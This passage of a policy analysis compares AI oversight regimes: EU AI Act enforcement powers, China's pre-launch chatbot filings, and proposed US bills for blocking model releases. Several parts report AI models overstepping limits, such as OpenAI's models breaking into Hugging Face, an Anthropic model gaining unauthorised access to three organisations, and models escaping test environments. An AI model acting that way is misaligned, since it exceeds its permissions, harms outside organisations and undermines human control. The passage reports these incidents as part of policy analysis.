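The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk means harm that could spread across the European market, such as large cyberattacks. CMS notes that the European Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities, so a developer can't be sure of escaping the rules by training a dangerous model using less computation. Developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will.

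Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, according to a summary by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. These duties have applied since August 2025, although developers of models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the duties to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

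In July 2026 the EU revised the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the Commission's main powers over models, which are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101. It changed only one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models, about how the Commission monitors codes of practice.

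### The Code of Practice

The Act does not explain in detail how a developer should "assess and mitigate" a systemic risk. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to provide that detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this by other means.

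Under the Code, a developer must examine at least four risks before a release: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, compares the results with limits it set in advance, and adds safeguards until the risk is within those limits. CMS says signatories must finish this process two weeks before the model goes on the EU market. The Code's list of risks is broader than the one in Anthropic's framework. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, its framework did not cover criminals using a model to hack.

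Signatories to the Code promise in its fourth commitment, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, to decide "whether or not to proceed" with a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. But each developer chooses its own limits on acceptable risk. CSET thinks setting them in advance at least prevents a company from adjusting them to suit a particular launch. That is true only if the company doesn't rewrite its framework first, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done with their voluntary frameworks.

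Because the duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from the Act, the Commission could conclude that a developer had broken Article 55 by setting its limit too high, even if the developer had stayed within that limit. No court has decided how much deference the Commission owes a developer's judgment about where to set the limit. The public would have little basis for an opinion, because the Code requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and risk reports only in limited circumstances.

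*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code set Europe "down the wrong path". No Chinese developer is on the list, although several publish models that Europeans can download.

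### From a request for information to a recall

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand a developer's safety documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off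 logging, so that the company can't watch how officials test its model. A developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine, whereas CAISI and METR get access only if the developer agrees.

When choosing experts, the Commission must consider contracts they have had with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. Accenture would therefore have difficulty qualifying to evaluate Anthropic.

The strongest power is in *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with its general duties, add safeguards, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Oddly, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". A court would still expect a withdrawal to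 be proportionate to the danger. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, the Act also borrows procedural rights from EU product law, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before a decision.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. A company could propose its own safeguards, as OpenAI did in Washington before releasing GPT-5.6, but it could not withdraw them without consequences once the Commission had made them binding.

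Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. The Commission gives the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

Even so, a rich company could in principle pay the fine and keep selling the model, because Article 101 has no daily penalty for continued defiance. The Digital Omnibus added a daily penalty for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, when the same company makes both the system and its model. The AI Office can now inspect those companies' premises in the EU and seek up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day they disobey. But these powers enforce the Act's rules on systems, such as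 its bans on certain uses, and the duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. The powers don't yet offer an obvious way to take a chatbot off the market on the grounds that its model is too good at hacking.

### Removal without prior approval

A developer that has completed its own assessment can release a model without waiting for the European Commission to approve it, so the EU rules are not a licensing system. The developer does have to notify the Commission that a large model is coming, which gives officials a chance to raise concerns.

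The Commission has one power that it could use before a release. Under Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation, it can order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and an apparent violation of the Act. If a developer announced a European launch and had plainly not tested the model for cyberattack risks, the Commission could arguably stop the launch. It would have a harder case against a developer that had done the tests, disclosed alarming results and judged the risk acceptable.

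A developer would also have a good argument that the Commission gave itself this power. The AI Act doesn't mention interim measures for models. It authorises the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for proceedings on fines, and a power to keep a product off the market looks like more than a procedural detail. The Commission could reply that its power to withdraw a model would be little use if it always came too late, especially for published weights. The Commission has not used Article 5(3) in any known case, so the argument is untested.

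### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and says it may use its formal powers if those dialogues are not enough. It gained those powers on 2 August 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).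 Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously talked publicly about a recall in connection with particular incidents.

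The Commission then began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic over a separate case in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss incidents of lost control. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which is one way to start an evaluation.

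Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this puts the developers' tests out of reach. The Commission could respond in at least two ways. It could argue that a model breaking into another company's servers is being tested "in real world conditions", which the exemption does not cover, although that phrase was probably meant for planned trials, not accidents. The better answer may be that a developer whose models repeatedly escape during tests has weak security and monitoring, which is relevant to the models it already sells in Europe. If the lawyers are right, the Act, much like a veto that takes effect only at release, does not cover incidents that happen during earlier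 testing.

The Commission was less involved with Mythos Preview. In the spring it was unclear whether the AI Office had access to the model, and CMS, citing Politico, describes the EU as largely left out of the discussions. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and quotes Virkkunen as saying that such access would become mandatory in August where necessary. CMS was unsure whether the Act applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, and thought the research exemption might protect the company. Anthropic would find that argument much harder to make for later models of this class, such as Fable 5, because they went on public sale.

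The AI Office may have too few people to evaluate many models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In late November, Uuk (2026) still described the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as questioning in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By early December, the Commission was not known to have fined a developer under the Act or requested the withdrawal of a model.

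### China's filing before launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the public. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

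Officially this is a filing, not a licence. A 2022 regulation created the algorithm register and gave companies ten working days after starting a service to file. For chatbots, however, the CAC built a separate, more demanding procedure that companies must complete before launch. A company applies to the CAC's provincial branch, officials there examine the documents and question the model, and the application then goes to Beijing. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving clearance. What happened in China therefore fits Turner Loesel's warning that a registration requirement can grow into a veto.

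A technical document from February 2024 explains what the company must test. It lists 31 risks, eight of which are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or harming the country's image. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy, theft of trade secrets and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

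The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It must put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss them. Before training, the company must also check a sample of its data for illegal material.

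These thresholds suit offensive or forbidden text, where officials can tolerate an occasional mistake. They would make little sense for the dangers that worry the European Commission, because a model that gave useful help with a nerve agent in 5 per cent of attempts would be alarming. The document has no equivalent of the British institute's simulated network attack. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the government's advisers revised in September 2025, does discuss weapons and loss of human control, but developers don't have to follow it.

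The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. An app that uses somebody else's registered model can go through a simpler local procedure. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI apps and other products that broke the rules, including unregistered services.

Under Article 2, the measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can use a model internally, or offer it only to customers abroad, without filing. Chinese laboratories also routinely publish model weights, which is not clearly a "service". Another company that uses those weights to run a chatbot for the Chinese public must file. A model could therefore be free to download worldwide while a chatbot built on it still awaits permission to launch in mainland China.

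### How the two systems compare

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| When officials usually act | After release | Before a public launch |
| What they mainly examine | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control | Political and other forbidden content |
| If officials do nothing | The model stays on sale | The service has to wait |
| Published weights | Covered above the threshold, if available in the EU | Generally covered only when someone runs a public service in China |
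| Models offered only abroad | Generally not covered | Not covered |
| Appeal | EU courts, with access to the Commission's file | Possible in principle, but no known case by a developer |

A filing in China often takes months, and the public cannot use the model in the meantime. A European developer can launch at once, but the Commission could then take months to remove the model if it asked for documents, evaluated the model, held a dialogue and then heard the company's objections. An interim order would be much faster, if the courts accept it.

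European regulators can act quickly when the law lets them. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT under privacy law, and OpenAI blocked Italian users the same day. It restored the service four weeks later, after changes that included clearer privacy notices and an age check. The withdrawal applied to one country and concerned a problem the company could fix, and the authority did not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

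A developer has far better protection in Europe than in China. When it receives the Commission's preliminary findings, it can see the documents behind them, and its outside lawyers can usually read the confidential ones. It can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, which can suspend the decision while the case continues. The full case could take years, so the ruling on suspension would matter most. Chinese law also lets companies contest administrative decisions, but a company whose filing is stuck may have no formal refusal to contest. The company also needs the CAC's goodwill for its next product, and American developers now face the same difficulty with the Commerce Department.

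Europe's approach is therefore more useful to an American legislator who wants officials to consider severe risks and courts to keep those officials in check. China's experience is a reason to define the grounds for a veto narrowly. It also shows that a government can review hundreds of services before launch, although reviewing answers to a fixed set of questions is much easier than finding out what a frontier model can do.

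### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no comparable statute. Its AI Security Institute has more experience of testing frontier models than most governments, but it cannot require a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but no such law is known to have passed. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to restrict access to an online service that seriously violates the Online Safety Act. This could affect some chatbots, but the Act covers illegal content and the protection of children, not dangerous capabilities such as attacking a power grid. When the American order of June 2026 cut off the institute's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Britain had no legal right to have it restored.

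### What a national block can't reach

One objection to any national veto is that a foreign laboratory can still publish the weights of a similar model. China's filing system would not prevent this, because it doesn't cover the publication of weights or a model's hacking ability. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7, for example, was available throughout the weeks when Fable 5 was offline.

European law covers foreign open-weight models. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from its documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk. However, the Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no European office or revenue. When the Italian data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, the company replied that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights.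 The AI Act's drafters recognised this problem and wrote in a recital that early notice is especially important for a model whose developer plans to publish its weights.

Blocking a hosted model has limits too. An American order can shut down an American model everywhere, as happened with Fable 5. A European order might only lead the developer to cut off European users, and a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. CMS finds it unclear whether the Act would apply to a model that was unavailable in the EU but used to attack systems there. CSET is more hopeful about requests for safeguards, because training a frontier model is so expensive that companies are unlikely to build a separate one for Europe. This argument is more plausible for changes to the model itself than for filters, which a company can switch on for one region.

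The objection is therefore strong when the danger is deliberate misuse and an equally capable open model already exists. It is weaker when open models are several months behind, because defenders can use the delay. A block may also deter less committed criminals for longer, since running the largest open models takes expensive hardware or a cloud account, which the provider can close.

The objection is much weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own use of the model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them, so stopping OpenAI would have prevented the break-in regardless of what a laboratory in Beijing had published. A government can also protect its own hospitals and power companies from an unreliable model by keeping it out of their systems, even if the same model is sold in a neighbouring country.

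Addressing misuse of open weights would require the countries where the leading laboratories are based to agree on what to test and when to hold a model back. Uuk reports that officials in Brussels hope for a global agreement on AI now that the American midterm elections are over. Chinese officials already review models before launch, so China could add hacking tests without creating a new agency. It would also have to extend the review to published weights, which would mean restricting the openness that has won its laboratories many foreign users.

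## Bills in Congress that would let the government block a release

Congress could replace the improvised controls of summer 2026 with a law that specifies which official can block a release, by what standard, and how that decision can be challenged in court. Members of both parties have proposed such laws, but none had passed by early December. The sponsors disagree most about whether developers should need approval before releasing a model or be free to release it unless an official stops them.

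### The first bipartisan bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it asked for, including model weights. A company that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

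The ban on release would apply only to companies that refused to cooperate. If a developer cooperated and its model did badly in testing, the department would have no power to block its release. The department would use the test results to propose a permanent system, which would take effect only if Congress passed it.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much longer draft called the Great American AI Act, which borrowed a good deal from the California and New York laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would have had to report some safety incidents that had not yet harmed anyone, which the state laws mostly don't require. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

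The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Obernolte and Trahan responded within weeks by introducing the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's number is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

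### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also let a licensed private body assess whether its precautions are good enough.

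The power to block would apply to frontier developers of any size. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm would have to reach the scale set in California's SB 53, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute to that harm by helping with a weapon, by escaping control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

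The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to be present but allows the harm to be some way off. A Secretary could therefore argue that any sufficiently dangerous model already on sale qualifies. The developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court would have to choose between the two arguments.

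An order would go through up to four stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
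3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which can cancel it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The appeal goes to the D.C. Circuit.

These rules would be a large improvement on what Anthropic got in June, which was 90 minutes, no written evidence and no appeal procedure. But they might not be faster. Anthropic negotiated its way out of the export controls in 18 days. If it had requested a hearing the day after an order under this bill, the Secretary could have taken until day 31 to decide.

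Courts also could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the section itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A company that thought the Secretary was punishing it for its opinions might not fit that exception, and could have to wait up to 45 days for review. The delay would invite an obvious constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court has required prompt judicial review of film censorship.

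A company that violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. A developer with sales of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop it. But a judge would have to issue an injunction against any company that violated an order, and anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover modified copies of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its output, which would make it harder to release the same abilities under a new name.

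An exclusivity clause would make this section of the bill the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any order that bypassed the section. The clause might not have stopped the June letter to Anthropic, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, not catastrophic risk. To challenge the letter under the clause, the company would have had to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason for it.

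The compute threshold is a more serious gap, for the reasons Ball and Ramakrishnan give, even though the bill also considers a company's spending, as they suggested. The department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so even the emergency powers would not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute until Congress changed the law.

### Independent verification organisations

Under the bill, most of the examination would be done by independent verification organisations, private bodies that would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This is similar to Gillian Hadfield's scheme, which Dean Ball supports.

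To get a licence, an organisation would submit its tests and methods, its procedure for recommending repairs, and evidence of its independence from the AI industry. Each very large developer would hire a licensed organisation, which could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. The organisation would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before the Under Secretary saw it. The assessments would include models used only inside the developer's company.

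The organisation would judge whether a developer's precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing faster medical research against a small chance of an epidemic, for example, is much harder than checking whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, and two competent organisations could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Hadfield wanted elected officials to make that judgment, but the bill leaves much of it to private assessors, subject to rules the Under Secretary would write.

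If an organisation finds problems, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The organisation then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to follow the advice, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some repairs compulsory. Unless they do, a developer could release the model despite a bad opinion. But an organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then issue an order.

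Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes this system, says fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes", as quoted by Capitol Releases. The bill would make verifiers partly accountable by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an organisation's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. This would not apply if the organisation had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning, so assessors would have a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

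Assessors would have a commercial reason to be lenient. Few companies have had $5 billion in revenue and spent $10 billion on AI in three years, so an assessor that offended one client might lose a large share of its market. The bill also protects licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Perhaps nobody would take the job without that protection, since no assessor could pay for a billion-dollar disaster, but it also means that a lenient assessor risks little besides its licence. Congress would receive an annual report on whether the market was working and whether the assessors were independent.

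### The Kill Switch Act and the ban on superintelligence

On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to have a way to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The power would apply to systems the department considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face that month.

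A shutdown power suits that kind of incident better than a review before release, because OpenAI was running the models itself. Such a power could not stop the use of a model whose weights have been published. The department would also need to learn of the emergency in time, and CISA, its cyber-defence agency, is short of staff.

The two July bills conflict. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would prevent any other law from authorising an order based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could argue that many of Homeland Security's shutdown orders were unenforceable. A single statute could avoid this by letting Commerce decide on releases and Homeland Security act in the first hours of an attack.

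The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. A developer could not get permission by passing a test, because building the system would itself be illegal.

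The ban's scope depends heavily on the list of precursors. With a short list, companies could get very close to superintelligence before breaking the law, but a long list would cover ordinary products. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argues that the bill would criminalise today's AI. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

### MONITOR, SAFE AI and the revised FRONTIER Act

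By early December there were three stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them for Transformer, a news site that generally favours regulation. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies. He wanted a law because voluntary arrangements would not reach every developer (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

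His MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. In July, OpenAI waited for an approval that the White House denied giving, and the act would make approval a legal requirement.

The SAFE AI Act would rely more on the government. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

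SAFE AI would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, limit the resources used to develop them, or require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A review at release could not do that, because a company could automate its research without releasing anything. But limiting how fast abilities grow requires a reliable way to measure them, and testers already struggle to find problems that the best models can't solve.

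*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes draft legislation that would include civil penalties, due process and "targeted emergency authority". The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Beyer, one of the sponsors, said they were still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice, so the terms may change.

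Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. It keeps the private verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the revision, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

The table compares the July text of the FRONTIER Act with the two newer proposals. A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

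| | FRONTIER Act, July text | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Standard | A block requires an imminent catastrophic risk | A release requires approval | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who may block | Commerce Secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
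| For how long | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | Until it approves the model | – |
| Internal use | Covered | – | Covered |
| Appeal | Hearing in the department, then federal court after a final order | – | Sponsors promise due process |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | – | Civil penalties |
| State laws | Overridden on three subjects; Trahan's revision spares stronger laws | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |
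| Start | Emergency orders at once; verifiers probably after a year or more | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

### Approval before release, or freedom unless stopped

The choice between an approval rule and a power to intervene matters most when the regulator is short of staff. An agency with two teams, each needing three weeks per model, could review about 34 models a year. If developers had 40 ready to release, an approval rule would leave six waiting even if they were safe, while a power to intervene would let six be released without review even if they were dangerous.

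The burden of proof also matters when tests are inconclusive. In 2025, several developers' tests did not settle whether their models could help someone develop biological weapons. If such a developer needed approval, it would have to satisfy the regulator despite the inconclusive results. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to establish that a foreseeable and material risk existed, and might fail for the same lack of evidence. Supporters of requiring approval think the burden should fall on the company because it profits from the release. Opponents answer that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, so a strict regulator could refuse almost any release.

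An approval rule gives officials more leverage over a developer, because they can extract a concession just by delaying approval. Turner Loesel sees this danger in licensing. An official who has to issue an order under the FRONTIER Act must eventually give reasons and defend them, which makes an improper demand riskier. But a developer that fears an order may ask for informal approval anyway, as OpenAI did.

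The argument for requiring approval before release is much stronger for open weights, since an order after publication can't recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act allows an order before release, but the Secretary might not know one was needed, because the developer can publish the risk report at the same time as the weights, as under SB 53. A verifier would at least be watching very large developers, but not a smaller laboratory with a powerful open model.

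Requiring developers to submit every covered model a few weeks before release would close much of that gap. The FRONTIER Act would still not be a licensing law as long as developers could release a model when officials raised no objection in time.

### Anthropic's draft

Since June, Anthropic has promoted a set of legislative proposals called the Advanced AI Framework. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

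Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set in SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies and their models periodically and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws.

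Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are today, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

The charge that it would be harder to stop a release is plausible. The narrow bypass behind the June order against Fable 5 probably would not have met a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Anthropic, the target of that order, stands to gain from a higher threshold. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers and also requires an imminent risk, and its exclusivity clause would limit officials too. The clearer difference is that the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes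 that a model commits by itself.

Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", which does not address how they compare with the FRONTIER Act. A company can reasonably want protection from an arbitrary order, especially after June, but good procedure would provide it without shortening the list of dangers that justify blocking a release.

### OpenAI's blueprint

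In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. It would require evaluations of frontier models but would not let the evaluator block a release. CAISI would play a central role, private assessors would do much of the work, and developers would remain liable for severe harms.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found three weaknesses in OpenAI's blueprint. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release before the requirement had real force. Most of the private assessors don't exist yet, and with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent. The hardest question was about liability, which is supposed to give the other duties consequences. The blueprint states it as a single principle and leaves others to work out a usable standard.

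An evaluation can be useful even if the government has no power to block a release. The public and potential victims learn about a danger from it, and a developer that ignored a warning would look careless in court. It does less to prevent rare disasters, because liability is a weak deterrent for them. OpenAI's plan would leave the final decision about those risks with the company, as it is now.

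### Preemption

State laws have been the hardest issue to settle. Companies want one set of national rules, while many safety groups fear that Congress will override state protections and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption of state rules. ArcaMax quoted him as saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The July text comes fairly close to meeting that test on frontier safety. It overrides state rules on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. In return, it requires annual audits, which California and New York do not, and a report within 72 hours of an incident. It also counts a loss of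 control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, which might have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, notes that states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. They could still protect children and enforce general consumer law. A state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, arguably falls outside all three subjects and would survive.

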